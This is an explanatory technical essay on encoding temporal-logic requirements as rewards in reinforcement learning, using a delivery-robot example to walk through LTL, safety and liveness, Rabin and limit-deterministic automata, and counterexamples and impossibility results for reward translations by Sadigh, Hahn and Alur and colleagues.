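Penalties, cost limits and impact measures turn what a designer wants into numbers that add up over a run. With temporal logic, the designer instead specifies which runs are acceptable, in a language that a program can check. Jansen and colleagues argue that reward engineering cannot capture such requirements in general. Whether they are right depends on what the language can express and on what it means for a learning agent to obey a formula.

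### Four requirements for a robot

The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. Its formulas start from labels, which are simple statements that are true or false at each step of a run. For the delivery robot, let *stairwell* be true whenever the robot is in the stairwell, *dock* whenever it is at its docking station, and *charger* at each step on which it arrives at the charger. The symbols ¬ and ∧ stand for "not" and "and", and four operators refer to time:

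- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds one step later.
- ψ U φ ("until") holds if φ holds now or at some later step, and ψ holds at every step before that.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.

Next and until are enough to define the other temporal operators. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, because φ always holds exactly when ¬φ never does.

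"Never enter the stairwell" becomes G ¬*stairwell*, and "reach the dock" becomes F *dock*. "Return to the dock infinitely often" is G F *dock*: at every step, the robot is at the dock or has another visit ahead of it. "Visit the charger exactly once" takes a longer formula, which Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use for a car that should stop at a petrol station exactly once:

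(¬*charger*) U (*charger* ∧ X G ¬*charger*).

The robot arrives at the charger exactly once.

LTL describes one run at a time, so it cannot express "always be able to return to the start". Computation tree logic can express this with its operator for "on at least one possible future". Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, prefers LTL for reinforcement learning, partly because an agent produces a single sequence of states and partly because programs can translate LTL into automata. Automata can also check some requirements that LTL cannot express, such as being at the dock on every second step, whatever happens in between. An omega-regular objective is any requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, which includes every LTL formula.

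### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguish two kinds of requirement on infinite runs. If a run violates a safety property, some finite beginning of the run already makes the violation irreparable. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning. They extend runs that end, such as one ending in a fall, by repeating the final state forever.

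"Never enter the stairwell" is a safety property, and the robot violates it the moment it enters. "Return to the dock infinitely often" is a liveness property. No finite observation can establish a violation, because a robot that has stayed away for a year could still return tomorrow and every day after that.

| Requirement | Can a finite run prove a violation? | Can a finite run prove success? |
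|---|---|---|
| Never enter the stairwell | Yes | No |
| Reach the dock | No | Yes |
| Return to the dock infinitely often | No | No |
| Visit the charger exactly once | Yes, by a second visit | No |

"Visit the charger exactly once" combines a safety property, "at most once", with a liveness property, "at least once", and is itself neither. A second visit breaks the requirement at an identifiable moment, but a robot that never visits the charger breaks it at no particular moment. Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement on infinite runs combines a safety property with a liveness property.

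The distinction matters for rewards because a designer can penalize the step on which the robot enters the stairwell, but a robot that stops returning to the dock never reaches a step at which it has failed. A deadline removes this difficulty. "Return to the dock within 100 steps of leaving it" is a safety property, since the robot breaks it on the hundredth step if it is still away. But the designer must choose the deadline, and a robot that returns after 101 steps has broken the rule.

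The definition of liveness allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including ones that are impossible in a particular environment, such as a wrecked robot climbing back up the stairs. Someone who knows that the robot cannot climb stairs can tell after a fall that it will never reach the dock. A learner can draw the same conclusion only if it knows which transitions are possible.

"Safety" also has a narrower meaning in temporal logic than in ordinary use. A hospital robot that never delivers a patient's medicine can do serious harm, but "eventually deliver the medicine" is a liveness property, not a safety property.

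### An automaton for "exactly once"

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. At each step of a run, it takes the current labels as input and moves to its next state according to a table. For "visit the charger exactly once", the automaton has three states: 0, 1 and 2+. It starts in 0 and moves to the next state with each arrival at the charger, until it reaches 2+ and stays there. On every other step, its state doesn't change.

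An automaton for finite sequences accepts or rejects an input based on the state it ends in. An infinite run has no last step, so the usual tests depend on which states recur. Under Büchi acceptance, the designer marks some states as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run that visits at least one of them infinitely often. In the charger example, only circle 1 is accepting. The automaton cannot return to circle 1 after leaving it, so it accepts a run only if it reaches circle 1 and stays there, which means that the robot visits the charger exactly once.

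Alpern and Schneider (1986) show in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* how to split such an automaton into its safety and liveness parts. Both constructions first delete every state from which acceptance is impossible, here 2+. For the safety part, the designer makes all the remaining states accepting. The result accepts runs with at most one visit and rejects any other run at the second visit, which has no matching transition. For the liveness part, the designer keeps the original accepting states and sends every missing transition to a new accepting state with no exit. The result accepts runs with at least one visit.

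Deterministic Büchi automata, in which the current state and the labels always fix the next state, cannot express some requirements. One example is F G *dock*, "eventually go to the dock and stay there forever". Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy this formula. If the robot stays at the dock, the automaton must eventually visit an accepting state. The robot could then leave for one step, return, and wait for the next visit to an accepting state before leaving again. Repeating this forever would produce a run that the automaton accepts, although the robot never settles at the dock.

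Rabin acceptance solves this with pairs of sets (A, R). The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits some state in A infinitely often and every state in R only finitely often. For F G *dock*, the automaton needs only two states, "home" when the robot is at the dock and "away" when it is not, and the single pair ({home}, {away}). Deterministic Rabin automata can check every omega-regular objective.

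### Automata that have to guess

A designer can also keep the simpler Büchi test and allow the automaton a choice of transitions. For F G *dock*, the automaton starts in a waiting state. At any step it may move to an accepting state, guessing that the robot will never leave the dock again. If the robot later leaves, the automaton has no transition and rejects. Such a nondeterministic automaton accepts a run if some sequence of guesses leads to acceptance.

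When the environment is random, an automaton that has to guess future events can make the probability of success look too low. Suppose a lift arrives at the next step with probability 0.5, and the requirement is "the lift arrives or it does not", which every run satisfies. A badly designed automaton might have to guess beforehand which will happen. It accepts every run, because one of the two guesses is always right. But an agent that has to make the guess before the lift moves will be right only half the time, so the probability of success appears to be 0.5 instead of 1.

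*From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) credits Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, who built on earlier work by Vardi, with a compromise called the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. The automaton can guess in its initial part, but once it enters its final part, which is deterministic and contains all the accepting states, it never leaves. These automata can check everything that general nondeterministic Büchi automata can. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis used them to decide whether a formula holds with probability 1. Researchers long preferred deterministic Rabin automata for calculating other probabilities.

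Limiting the guesses to the initial part does not by itself solve the problem with the lift, because that automaton guesses only once, at the start. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the paper that Jansen and colleagues cite, therefore uses a translation that produces automata termed suitable. With these, an agent that makes the best guesses can achieve the true maximum probability of satisfying the formula. In the dock example, the agent can wait to guess until the robot is at the dock and able to stay.

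### Building history into the state

An agent may need to know what has already happened in order to satisfy a formula. Suppose the robot must visit the charger exactly once. From the lobby, it can wait or go to the charger, and it always returns to the lobby after a visit. Le and colleagues use an environment with this structure for their petrol-station example. If a policy depends only on the robot's position, the probability of going to the charger is the same every time the robot is in the lobby. If that probability is zero, the robot never visits the charger. If it is above zero, the robot visits infinitely often with probability 1. No such policy can therefore produce exactly one visit with a probability above zero.

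The product MDP supplies the missing information by combining the environment with the automaton:

1. Pair each environment state s with each automaton state q. The pair (s, q) is a state of the product.
2. Start from the pair of starting states, here (lobby, 0).
3. When the agent takes action a in (s, q) and the environment moves to s′, use the labels of that step to find the automaton's next state q′. The product moves to (s′, q′) with the same probability as the environment's move from s to s′.
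4. Carry over the acceptance test, so that (s, q) is accepting if q is.

The lobby now appears as three states, (lobby, 0), (lobby, 1) and (lobby, 2+). A policy that depends only on the current product state can send the robot to the charger from (lobby, 0) and keep it in (lobby, 1) forever, which satisfies the formula with probability 1. In the original environment, the same policy needs to track only whether the robot has visited the charger.

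If the automaton is limit-deterministic, the agent also has to make the automaton's nondeterministic choices. Shao's product gives the agent an extra action for each possible choice, and taking that action changes the automaton's state without moving the robot.

The product turns a question about infinite runs into one about reaching certain states. An end component is a set of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and get from any state to any other. It is accepting if the agent can satisfy the acceptance test while staying inside it. In the charger example, the only accepting end component consists of waiting in (lobby, 1). A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula. Hahn and colleagues explain that the maximum satisfaction probability over all policies equals the maximum probability of entering an accepting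 end component and staying there. If the trip to the charger carried a 2 per cent chance of a fatal fall, this maximum would be 0.98.

A learner does not know the transition probabilities needed to calculate this maximum, but it can still run the automaton alongside the environment and track the current pair, provided that the labels are correct. If the robot's sensors cannot detect when it enters the stairwell, the automaton will not register the entry. The formula also constrains only what has a label, so a robot that meets all four requirements may still knock over plants.

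The product can also become large. For "visit every office once before returning to any of them", the automaton must record which offices the robot has visited. Ten offices give 1,024 possible sets of visited offices, so the product can have more than a thousand times as many states as the building has positions.

### What it means for a learner to obey a formula

The agent's task varies across papers on learning with temporal logic. In many, the only objective is to find a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Hahn and colleagues state this problem, and the learning algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) has the same aim.

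Maximising the probability of satisfying a requirement differs from maximising how often its target condition holds. Suppose one policy always brings the robot to the dock every ten steps. Another keeps it at the dock forever with probability 0.5 and away from the dock forever otherwise. For G F *dock*, the satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.5, so the first policy is better. But if the robot earned 1 point for each step at the dock, the first policy would average 0.1 points per step and the second 0.5.

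If the delivery robot only maximises the probability of satisfying "never enter the stairwell", it will avoid the short route, which carries a 2 per cent risk of a fall. But it has no reason to take the long route rather than stand at the depot forever, since both satisfy the formula with probability 1. A designer who also wants parcels delivered may therefore prefer to keep the satisfaction probability above a threshold and maximise a separate reward. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, an autonomous taxi earns rewards for picking up and dropping off passengers, while its probability of a collision must stay below 0.5 per cent.

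If the designer instead accepts a satisfaction probability of 0.99 per delivery and removes the penalty for falling, the task is a constrained MDP in which a fall has cost 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01. As in the earlier choice between two routes, the best permitted policy chooses between two options with equal probability, and no fixed penalty for falling makes it the only optimal policy.

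A third demand is that the agent never violate the requirement during training. Jansen and colleagues relax this to allow violations with small probability. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) combines a threshold with a separate reward and requires the agent to meet the threshold in every episode, including the first. The agent must know which next states are possible after each action and which are sufficiently likely, but it doesn't need the exact transition probabilities.

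The formulas in that paper have a time limit. Without one, requiring a liveness property to hold during training would have no effect, because training is finite and no finite run is enough to establish a violation.

Most theorems about whether rewards can replace formulas concern the satisfaction probability of the finished policy. Alur et al. and Le et al., for example, both ask whether the policies that maximise a reward also maximise this probability. Maximising a reward that passed this test would produce a policy that meets any achievable threshold on that probability, but the robot might never deliver a parcel. It could also fall during training, because the test applies only to optimal policies. Even if no reward passes the test for some formula, a penalty might still keep a taxi's collisions below 0.5 per cent.

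Jansen and colleagues focus mainly on thresholds and on safety during training. They also build their shield for constraints much simpler than temporal-logic constraints in general, since each requires the agent to avoid a set of unsafe states, as in "never enter the stairwell".

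## Rewards read off a Rabin automaton: two counterexamples and a repair

Jansen and colleagues cite a single paper, by Hahn and colleagues, for their claim that reward engineering cannot capture temporal-logic constraints in general. Hahn and colleagues describe two small environments in which one method of turning a formula into a reward fails, then give a different reward that works for every omega-regular objective.

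### A reward for each Rabin pair

The recipe comes from Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They wanted an agent to learn to satisfy an LTL formula without knowing the transition probabilities. Their method translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and combines it with the environment in a product MDP. Each Rabin pair has a good set, to be visited infinitely often, and a bad set, to be visited only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues turn each pair into a reward function:

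- a positive reward w_G in every good state,
- a negative reward w_B in every bad state,
- zero everywhere else.

For the task "eventually go to the dock and stay there forever", the robot might earn 1 point for each step at the dock and lose 10 for each step elsewhere. If it eventually stays at the dock forever, it loses points only finitely many times and then earns 1 point at every step.

The agent trains separately on each pair to maximise discounted reward, so an automaton with three pairs produces three policies. The designer then checks which policies satisfy the formula with probability 1 by examining the sets of states where each policy's runs can end up.

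Suppose some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that, for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the reward then also satisfies the formula with probability 1, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. They conjectured that suitable rewards would also maximise the satisfaction probability when no policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1.

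Two simulations tested the method. In one, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third. In the other, a controller set the signals at two road junctions to keep the queues short. The learned controller often satisfied its formula. Both automata had only one Rabin pair, so neither test could expose the problem that arises with two.

Hahn and colleagues restate the guarantee in terms of limit-average reward. In a finite MDP, a single policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and that policy also earns the highest limit-average reward. A claim about all discount factors near 1 is therefore also a claim about limit-average reward.

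### Two docks and a stairwell

The first counterexample is a grid of four cells. To fit it to the delivery robot, call them the lobby, the east dock, the south dock and the stairwell. The robot starts in the lobby and has two actions. "Rest" keeps it where it is, and "go" moves it at random to one of the two neighbouring cells:

| From | With probability p | With probability 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
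| Lobby | East dock | South dock |
| East dock | Lobby | Stairwell |
| South dock | Stairwell | Lobby |

The robot has to settle at one of the docks forever and never enter the stairwell:

(F G *east* ∨ F G *south*) ∧ G ¬*stairwell*,

where ∨ means "or". This is easy to satisfy with certainty. The robot goes once, arrives at one dock or the other, and rests there.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for each dock. Under the east dock's pair, a step at the south dock is bad, since otherwise the pair would accept a robot that keeps moving between the two docks. The robot is therefore penalized at least as much per step for resting at the south dock as for having entered the stairwell. It loses nothing by leaving, and it may get back to the lobby and try again to reach the east dock.

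Let V be the highest probability of reaching the east dock from the lobby. The robot gets there directly with probability p. Otherwise it arrives at the south dock, from which it returns to the lobby with probability 1 − p and enters the stairwell with probability p. So

V = p + (1 − p)²V, which gives V = p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1/(2 − p).

The policy that earns the most under the east dock's reward satisfies the formula with this probability, because every run that misses the east dock ends in the stairwell. With the south dock's reward, the robot reaches its preferred dock directly with probability 1 − p, and returns to the lobby from the other dock with probability p:

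V = (1 − p) + p²V, which gives V = (1 − p) / (1 − p²) = 1/(1 + p).

If p is 0.5, both policies succeed with probability 2/3. If p is 0.9, the east dock's reward leads to success with probability 0.91 and the south dock's with probability 0.53. The designer's final check would show that neither policy is certain to succeed, but it would not produce the policy that is. A larger penalty doesn't help either, because it also applies to resting at the wrong dock.

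A very simple reward produces the right behaviour in this grid. The designer gives the robot 1 point for each step it rests at either dock, as long as it has not entered the stairwell. The robot then goes once and rests wherever it arrives, for every discount factor and every p strictly between 0 and 1. The counterexample therefore shows only that rewarding a single pair chosen in advance can fail.

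However, the simple reward would not work everywhere. In another building, a conveyor might carry a resting robot back and forth between the two docks. The robot would earn a point at every step on the conveyor without ever settling at either dock. If the only alternative were a route that settles it at one dock with probability 0.9, the conveyor would have the higher expected reward.

### Certain success against frequent reward

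The other counterexample uses only one Rabin pair, whose bad set is empty. The formula requires the agent to visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one. From the starting cell, one action satisfies the formula with certainty. A second action leads to one green cell with probability p and to a different green cell otherwise. When p is above 0.5, taking the second action gives the highest limit-average reward, even though it risks violating the formula.

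A version with the delivery robot shows why. The robot must keep returning to a dock forever and never enter the stairwell. It can follow a circuit that reaches a dock every second step. It can also take a gamble that, with probability p, brings it to a dock where it can stay, and otherwise drops it down the stairwell. If each step at a dock earns 1 point, the circuit averages 0.5 points per step and the gamble averages p. With p = 0.9, the robot takes the gamble and accepts a 10 per cent chance of a fall, even though the circuit is certain to succeed. Discounting at γ = 0.99 leads to the same choice, since the circuit earns about 50 points and the gamble about 90.

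In this version, a penalty could help if the designer used an equivalent automaton whose bad set contains the state that records a fall. If the robot then loses R points for every step after a fall, the gamble averages p − (1 − p)R, and the circuit is better once R exceeds (p − 0.5)/(1 − p). That threshold is 4 for p = 0.9 and 49 for p = 0.99, so the designer needs to know something about p to choose R. Two automata that accept exactly the same runs can thus lead to different behaviour under the same recipe.

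When the task is only "return to the dock infinitely often", the pair contains no states to penalise. In the earlier comparison, the recipe therefore ranks the policy with an even chance of staying at the dock forever above the one that visits it every ten steps, whatever the value of w_B.

### Two gaps in the proof

Each counterexample corresponds to a gap in the 2014 proof. The proof relies on the proposition that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 only if a single pair accepts all its runs. Sadigh and colleagues omit the argument for this, writing that it follows from their definition. But the definition lets different runs satisfy different pairs. In the four-cell grid, runs that end at the east dock satisfy one pair and runs that end at the south dock satisfy the other.

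The proof also compares a failing policy with a satisfying one, starting from a state where the failing policy has become stuck, and assumes that the satisfying policy would still succeed from there. This assumption need not hold, because a policy can satisfy the formula with certainty by never entering such a state. For example, the robot stays out of the stairwell by following the circuit, but following the circuit does not help once the robot has fallen.

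According to Hahn and colleagues, an extension of the method that Hiromoto and Ushio published in 2015 can also fail to find the best policy.

### A sink that the agent reaches by succeeding

Hahn and colleagues replace the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single set of accepting transitions and no bad set. In the four-cell grid, the agent waits until it reaches a dock, then takes an extra action that commits the automaton to that dock, so it no longer has to commit before it knows where it will arrive. Every later step at that dock is accepting.

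They then modify the product MDP:

1. Add a new state t, called the sink, which the agent can never leave.
2. Choose a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition now leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ.
3. Multiply the original probabilities of that transition's other destinations by ζ.
4. Pay 1 point for every step in the sink and nothing anywhere else.

A run that reaches the sink has a limit-average reward of 1, and every other run has 0. A policy's expected reward is therefore the probability that it reaches the sink. The learner can use this reward without knowing the transition probabilities, because a program can toss a biased coin after each accepting transition to decide whether the run moves to the sink.

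This removes the advantage of frequent visits. After n accepting transitions, the robot is still outside the sink with probability ζⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A robot on the circuit therefore reaches the sink with probability 1, whether it passes a dock every second step or every hundredth. A robot that takes the gamble reaches the sink with probability p if the losing branch has no accepting transitions.

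The only error comes from accepting transitions on runs that later fail. Suppose a robot passes the dock k times and is then locked out forever. It violates "return to the dock infinitely often", but it has had k chances to enter the sink and does so with probability 1 − ζᵏ. The proof works by bounding this error.

Take any policy that depends only on the current product state, and let a be its satisfaction probability in the original product. With probability 1, a run eventually settles into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If that set contains an accepting transition, the run uses it infinitely often and reaches the sink with probability 1. If not, the run can no longer reach the sink. The two probabilities can therefore differ only because of accepting transitions before the run settles. If f is the expected number of these, then

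a ≤ probability of reaching the sink ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

A finite product has finitely many policies that pick one action per state. Let δ be the difference between the highest and next-highest distinct satisfaction probabilities among these policies, and let F be the largest value of f for any policy and starting state. If (1 − ζ)F is smaller than δ, the error is too small to rank an inferior policy above the best one. So for every environment and every omega-regular objective, there is a threshold for ζ above which the reward-maximising policy also maximises the satisfaction probability.

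### Choosing ζ without knowing the probabilities

The threshold depends on F and δ, which depend on the transition probabilities. Suppose the robot must return to a dock infinitely often and has two routes. The first has a 0.4 probability of leading to a dock the robot can always return to, and otherwise locks the robot out at once. The second leads to a dock whose door jams with probability q after each visit, locking the robot out forever. For any q above zero, the door eventually jams, so the second route satisfies the requirement with probability zero.

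On the second route, the robot reaches the sink with probability (1 − ζ)/(1 − ζ(1 − q)). If q is 0.01 and ζ is 0.99, this probability is 0.50, and the robot wrongly prefers the second route. Raising ζ to 0.999 lowers the probability to 0.09, and the robot chooses correctly. But if q is 0.001, the probability at ζ = 0.999 is 0.50 again. The proof guarantees the right choice for any ζ above 0.996 when q is 0.01, and above 0.9996 when q is 0.001. For any fixed ζ, some small enough q makes the robot choose the wrong route, so a designer without a lower bound on q cannot be sure that ζ is high enough.

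This difficulty disappears, at least in theory, if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. A policy that could fail has a positive probability of never reaching the sink, so it scores below 1 for every ζ. Any ζ therefore works in the case Sadigh and colleagues set out to solve.

Even then, ζ matters in practice, as Hahn and colleagues found with a 41-state test environment called "deferred". The agent chooses once between two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions all along it but ends where the agent can never satisfy the objective. The second has no accepting transitions until it reaches a place where the agent can satisfy the objective forever. The second chain is the right choice because its satisfaction probability is 1, while the first chain's is 0.

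They trained Q-learning agents at different values of ζ, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each, and averaged five experiments per value. When ζ was close to 0, the agents nearly always reached the sink before the end of the first chain, so Q-learning estimated the same value for the chains. The resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimated value of the first chain fell. Once the difference was large enough for the software to detect, the satisfaction probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for the first chain reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

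The theorem assumes exact values, so it is consistent with this result. With 20 accepting transitions on the failing chain and ζ = 0.5, for example, the two chains differ in value by about one part in a million, and a learner working from samples can easily miss that difference.

Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 small models, including both counterexamples and the two case studies from 2014. A separate program with full access to each model confirmed the satisfaction probabilities the learner computed. The best achievable probability was below 1 in two of the models. The largest environment had 122 states, so the tests support the theory but do not establish that the method works on large problems. Shao wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear how to choose the settings that make such methods optimal in practice, and that the methods with guarantees needed a great deal of experience.

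### Paying the reward earlier

A high ζ also delays the reward. At ζ = 0.99, a successful robot makes an average of 100 accepting transitions before it enters the sink and gets any reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that this requires long training episodes. They instead give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition and end the run with probability 1 − ζ each time. Since every accepting transition has the same chance of ending the run, the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the sink divided by 1 − ζ. Policies therefore keep the same ranking, but the agent gets feedback sooner.

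This replaces the reward in the sink with a different one that ranks policies the same way. Despite the name, it is not potential-based shaping.

The same paper describes the method as an unusual form of discounting. The first accepting transition earns 1 point, the next ζ, the one after that ζ², and so on. Steps without an accepting transition cause no discounting, so a robot loses nothing by taking longer between visits. The table compares the rewards for the circuit and the gamble with p = 0.9, assuming a losing gamble never passes a dock.

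| Measure | Circuit | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.9 |
| Limit-average reward, 1 point per step at a dock | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Probability of reaching the sink | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total, discounted by ζ = 0.99 only at accepting transitions | 100 | 90 |

The second and fourth rows give 1 point for the same events and differ only in how the points add up. The failure in the gamble therefore comes from measuring reward per unit of time.

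*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already combined rewards with discounting that depends on the formula. Its method uses two discount parameters that have to be chosen together, while the 2020 version needs only one. Another 2020 paper, *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues), provides translations into total reward and limit-average reward.

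### An impossibility result for Rabin automata

The counterexamples left open whether a better reward could make Rabin automata work. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) show that no reward can do so under two conditions. First, the reward may depend on the automaton's transitions and on parameters chosen for the environment, such as ζ, but it cannot use any memory beyond the automaton's own states. Second, it must reproduce the formula's comparison between any two policies, up to an arbitrarily small tolerance, which is a stronger requirement than getting the best policy right.

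The proof concerns the set of automaton states that a run visits infinitely often. If a suitable reward exists, the union of accepted sets must also be accepted whenever some run can visit all of its states infinitely often. The same must hold for rejected sets. Rabin automata always meet the condition for rejected sets but can fail the one for accepted sets. In the two-dock example, a run may keep returning to the east dock alone or to the south dock alone, but not to both.

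Suppose the robot can move freely between the docks. Staying at the east dock and staying at the south dock both satisfy the formula with certainty, so a faithful reward must make both policies optimal or nearly so. With discounted reward, choosing at random among optimal actions is also optimal. Tossing a coin at every step to pick a dock would therefore be optimal too, although the robot would keep moving between the docks and violate the formula.

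The 2022 paper calls an objective "convex" if such mixtures of optimal policies are always optimal, and states that limit-average reward is convex. A small example contradicts this. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each step it stays at its current dock and nothing when it switches. Always choosing the east dock and always choosing the south dock both average 1 point per step from either starting point, because a single switch does not affect the average. Choosing between the docks by coin toss at every step averages only 0.5. The argument therefore covers discounted reward but, as it stands, leaves the limit-average case open.

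The result also depends more on the automaton than on the formula. Hahn and colleagues list several other kinds of automaton for which suitable rewards exist, including parity automata, which can check every omega-regular objective. For the requirement to settle at one of two docks, the smallest Rabin automaton with acceptance defined on transitions has one state, while the smallest deterministic parity automaton has two. The extra state provides the memory that the reward lacked. For more complicated formulas, converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton can multiply the number of states by a factorial.

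### Does the paper support the sentence that cites it?

The counterexamples support a narrower claim than the one Jansen and colleagues make. If an agent maximises limit-average reward, or discounted reward with a discount factor close to 1, then rewarding the good set and penalising the bad set of one Rabin pair can lead it away from a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty.

The paper's main theorem, however, shows that every omega-regular objective, and so every LTL formula, has a reward whose optimal policies maximise the satisfaction probability, given a high enough ζ. According to the abstract of the published version, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), the choice of automaton "sidesteps difficulties that have marred previous proposals". In their review, Jansen and colleagues cite the 2018 preprint as evidence against rewards, but a few sentences later they also list it among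 methods that use temporal-logic specifications to guide learning.

One reason for caution is that the right ζ depends on unknown probabilities. The 2019 theorem establishes only that a sufficient ζ exists in each environment. It leaves open whether some other reward could avoid this dependence, a question that later work on discounted rewards takes up. The sentence could also be defended by defining reward engineering narrowly, as adjusting numbers on the environment's own states and adding them up in the usual way. That definition excludes the repair, which adds an automaton and a sink. This defense is weaker because the recipe that the counterexamples refute also uses an automaton, so they do not test the narrow definition directly.

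The counterexamples also have little bearing on the simpler constraints that Jansen and colleagues enforce with their shield. Both depend on a liveness requirement, either settling at a dock or returning to one. For "never enter the stairwell" alone, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each step before the first entry and 0 afterwards. The limit-average reward then equals the probability of never entering, so maximising one maximises the other. That reward still would not get parcels delivered or prevent a fall during training, and these two limitations are better arguments for a shield than the result that Jansen and colleagues cite.

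## Which temporal-logic constraints a reward can express

The sink reward works for every omega-regular objective, but how high ζ must be depends on transition probabilities that the designer does not know. Alur and colleagues asked which constraints have a reward that is correct whatever those probabilities are. They proved that even "never enter the stairwell" has no such reward if rewards are discounted. For limit-average rewards, a 2024 theorem shows that every omega-regular objective has one, provided that the reward has enough memory.

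### One reward for every set of probabilities

Here, a translation is a program that produces a reward from a formula and an environment's states, actions, starting state and labels, without access to the transition probabilities. The translation is optimality-preserving if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

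The problem would be much easier if the program knew the probabilities, because it could then calculate the best policy and give the robot 1 point for each step on which it followed that policy. The reward would need to have at least as much memory as the policy.

The definition concerns only the optimal policies. It does not require the reward to rank the other policies correctly, as Skalse and Abate do, or to make every satisfactory policy optimal. This requirement is fairly weak, so proving that no reward can meet it is a stronger result.

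The definition also leaves the environment unchanged. The ζ construction adds a sink state, so Alur and colleagues treat it separately, as a reduction that changes the environment in a way a program can simulate without knowing the transition probabilities.

### A risk taken once and a risk taken at every step

Suppose the delivery robot must never enter the stairwell and can work permanently either in the annexe or on the landing. The annexe has no stairs, but to reach it the robot must pass the stairwell once, and it falls in with probability 0.1. On the landing, it falls in with probability 0.001 at every step. The robot chooses where to work on its first step, and the risk begins on the second.

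In the annexe, the robot satisfies the constraint with probability 0.9. On the landing, it falls after 1,000 steps on average and is certain to fall eventually, so it satisfies the constraint with probability zero.

Now suppose the designer penalises the first fall and discounts at γ = 0.99. The expected discounted penalty for choosing the annexe is 0.1γ, or 0.099 times the size of the penalty. If q is the risk per step on the landing, the corresponding figure there is

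γq + γ²(1 − q)q + γ³(1 − q)²q + … = γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)),

which is 0.090 for q = 0.001. The robot therefore chooses the landing. A larger penalty changes nothing, because it multiplies both figures by the same amount. With a penalty of 500 points, the robot expects to lose 49.5 points in the annexe and 45 on the landing. With 5,000 points, it expects to lose 495 and 450.

A higher discount factor corrects this case, but not every case like it:

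| Discount factor | Risk per step on the landing | Annexe | Landing | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.090 | Landing |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.500 | Annexe |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.091 | Landing |

The robot chooses the annexe only if γ exceeds (1 − 10q)/(1 − q), which is roughly 1 − 9q when q is small. For any γ below 1, a small enough q makes the robot choose the landing.

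The robot's choice still makes some sense, however. Discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the robot stops operating with probability 1 − γ after each step, and the table gives its chances of falling before it stops. At γ = 0.99, it operates for about 100 steps on average, and over that short a period the landing is slightly safer. The failure arises because the formula covers all time, but the discounted penalty covers only a limited period.

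### Why no discounted reward escapes

A cleverer reward might do better than a simple penalty for falling. It could subtract points for working on the landing at all, or keep a record of everything the robot has done. Alur and colleagues prove that no such reward solves the problem in general. Their proof is for reaching a state, and they note that it is easy to modify for avoiding one. Applied to the landing and the annexe, the argument has four steps:

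1. Suppose some discounted reward worked for every q. If q were zero, the landing would satisfy the constraint with certainty and the annexe only with probability 0.9. The reward must therefore value the landing more highly, by some margin ε. If the two were equal, choosing the annexe would be optimal for the reward but not for the constraint.
2. Rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which does not change the optimal policies. Everything after step t is then worth at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this less than ε/2.
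3. Now let q be slightly above zero, so small that the robot almost never falls in the first t steps. Its rewards up to step t are then almost always what they would have been with q at zero, and later rewards are too small to matter. The value of the landing therefore changes by less than ε, and the reward still favours it.
4. But for any q above zero, a robot on the landing eventually falls with certainty. The reward therefore selects a policy with satisfaction probability zero over one with 0.9.

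For example, with γ = 0.99 and a margin of 1 point, t = 528 is late enough, and the reward gives the wrong result for any q below about one in 106,000.

This happens because the satisfaction probability on the landing drops from 1 to 0 as soon as q rises above zero, while the value of any discounted reward changes gradually. The argument also covers rewards that depend on the robot's whole history, so adding memory to the reward does not help.

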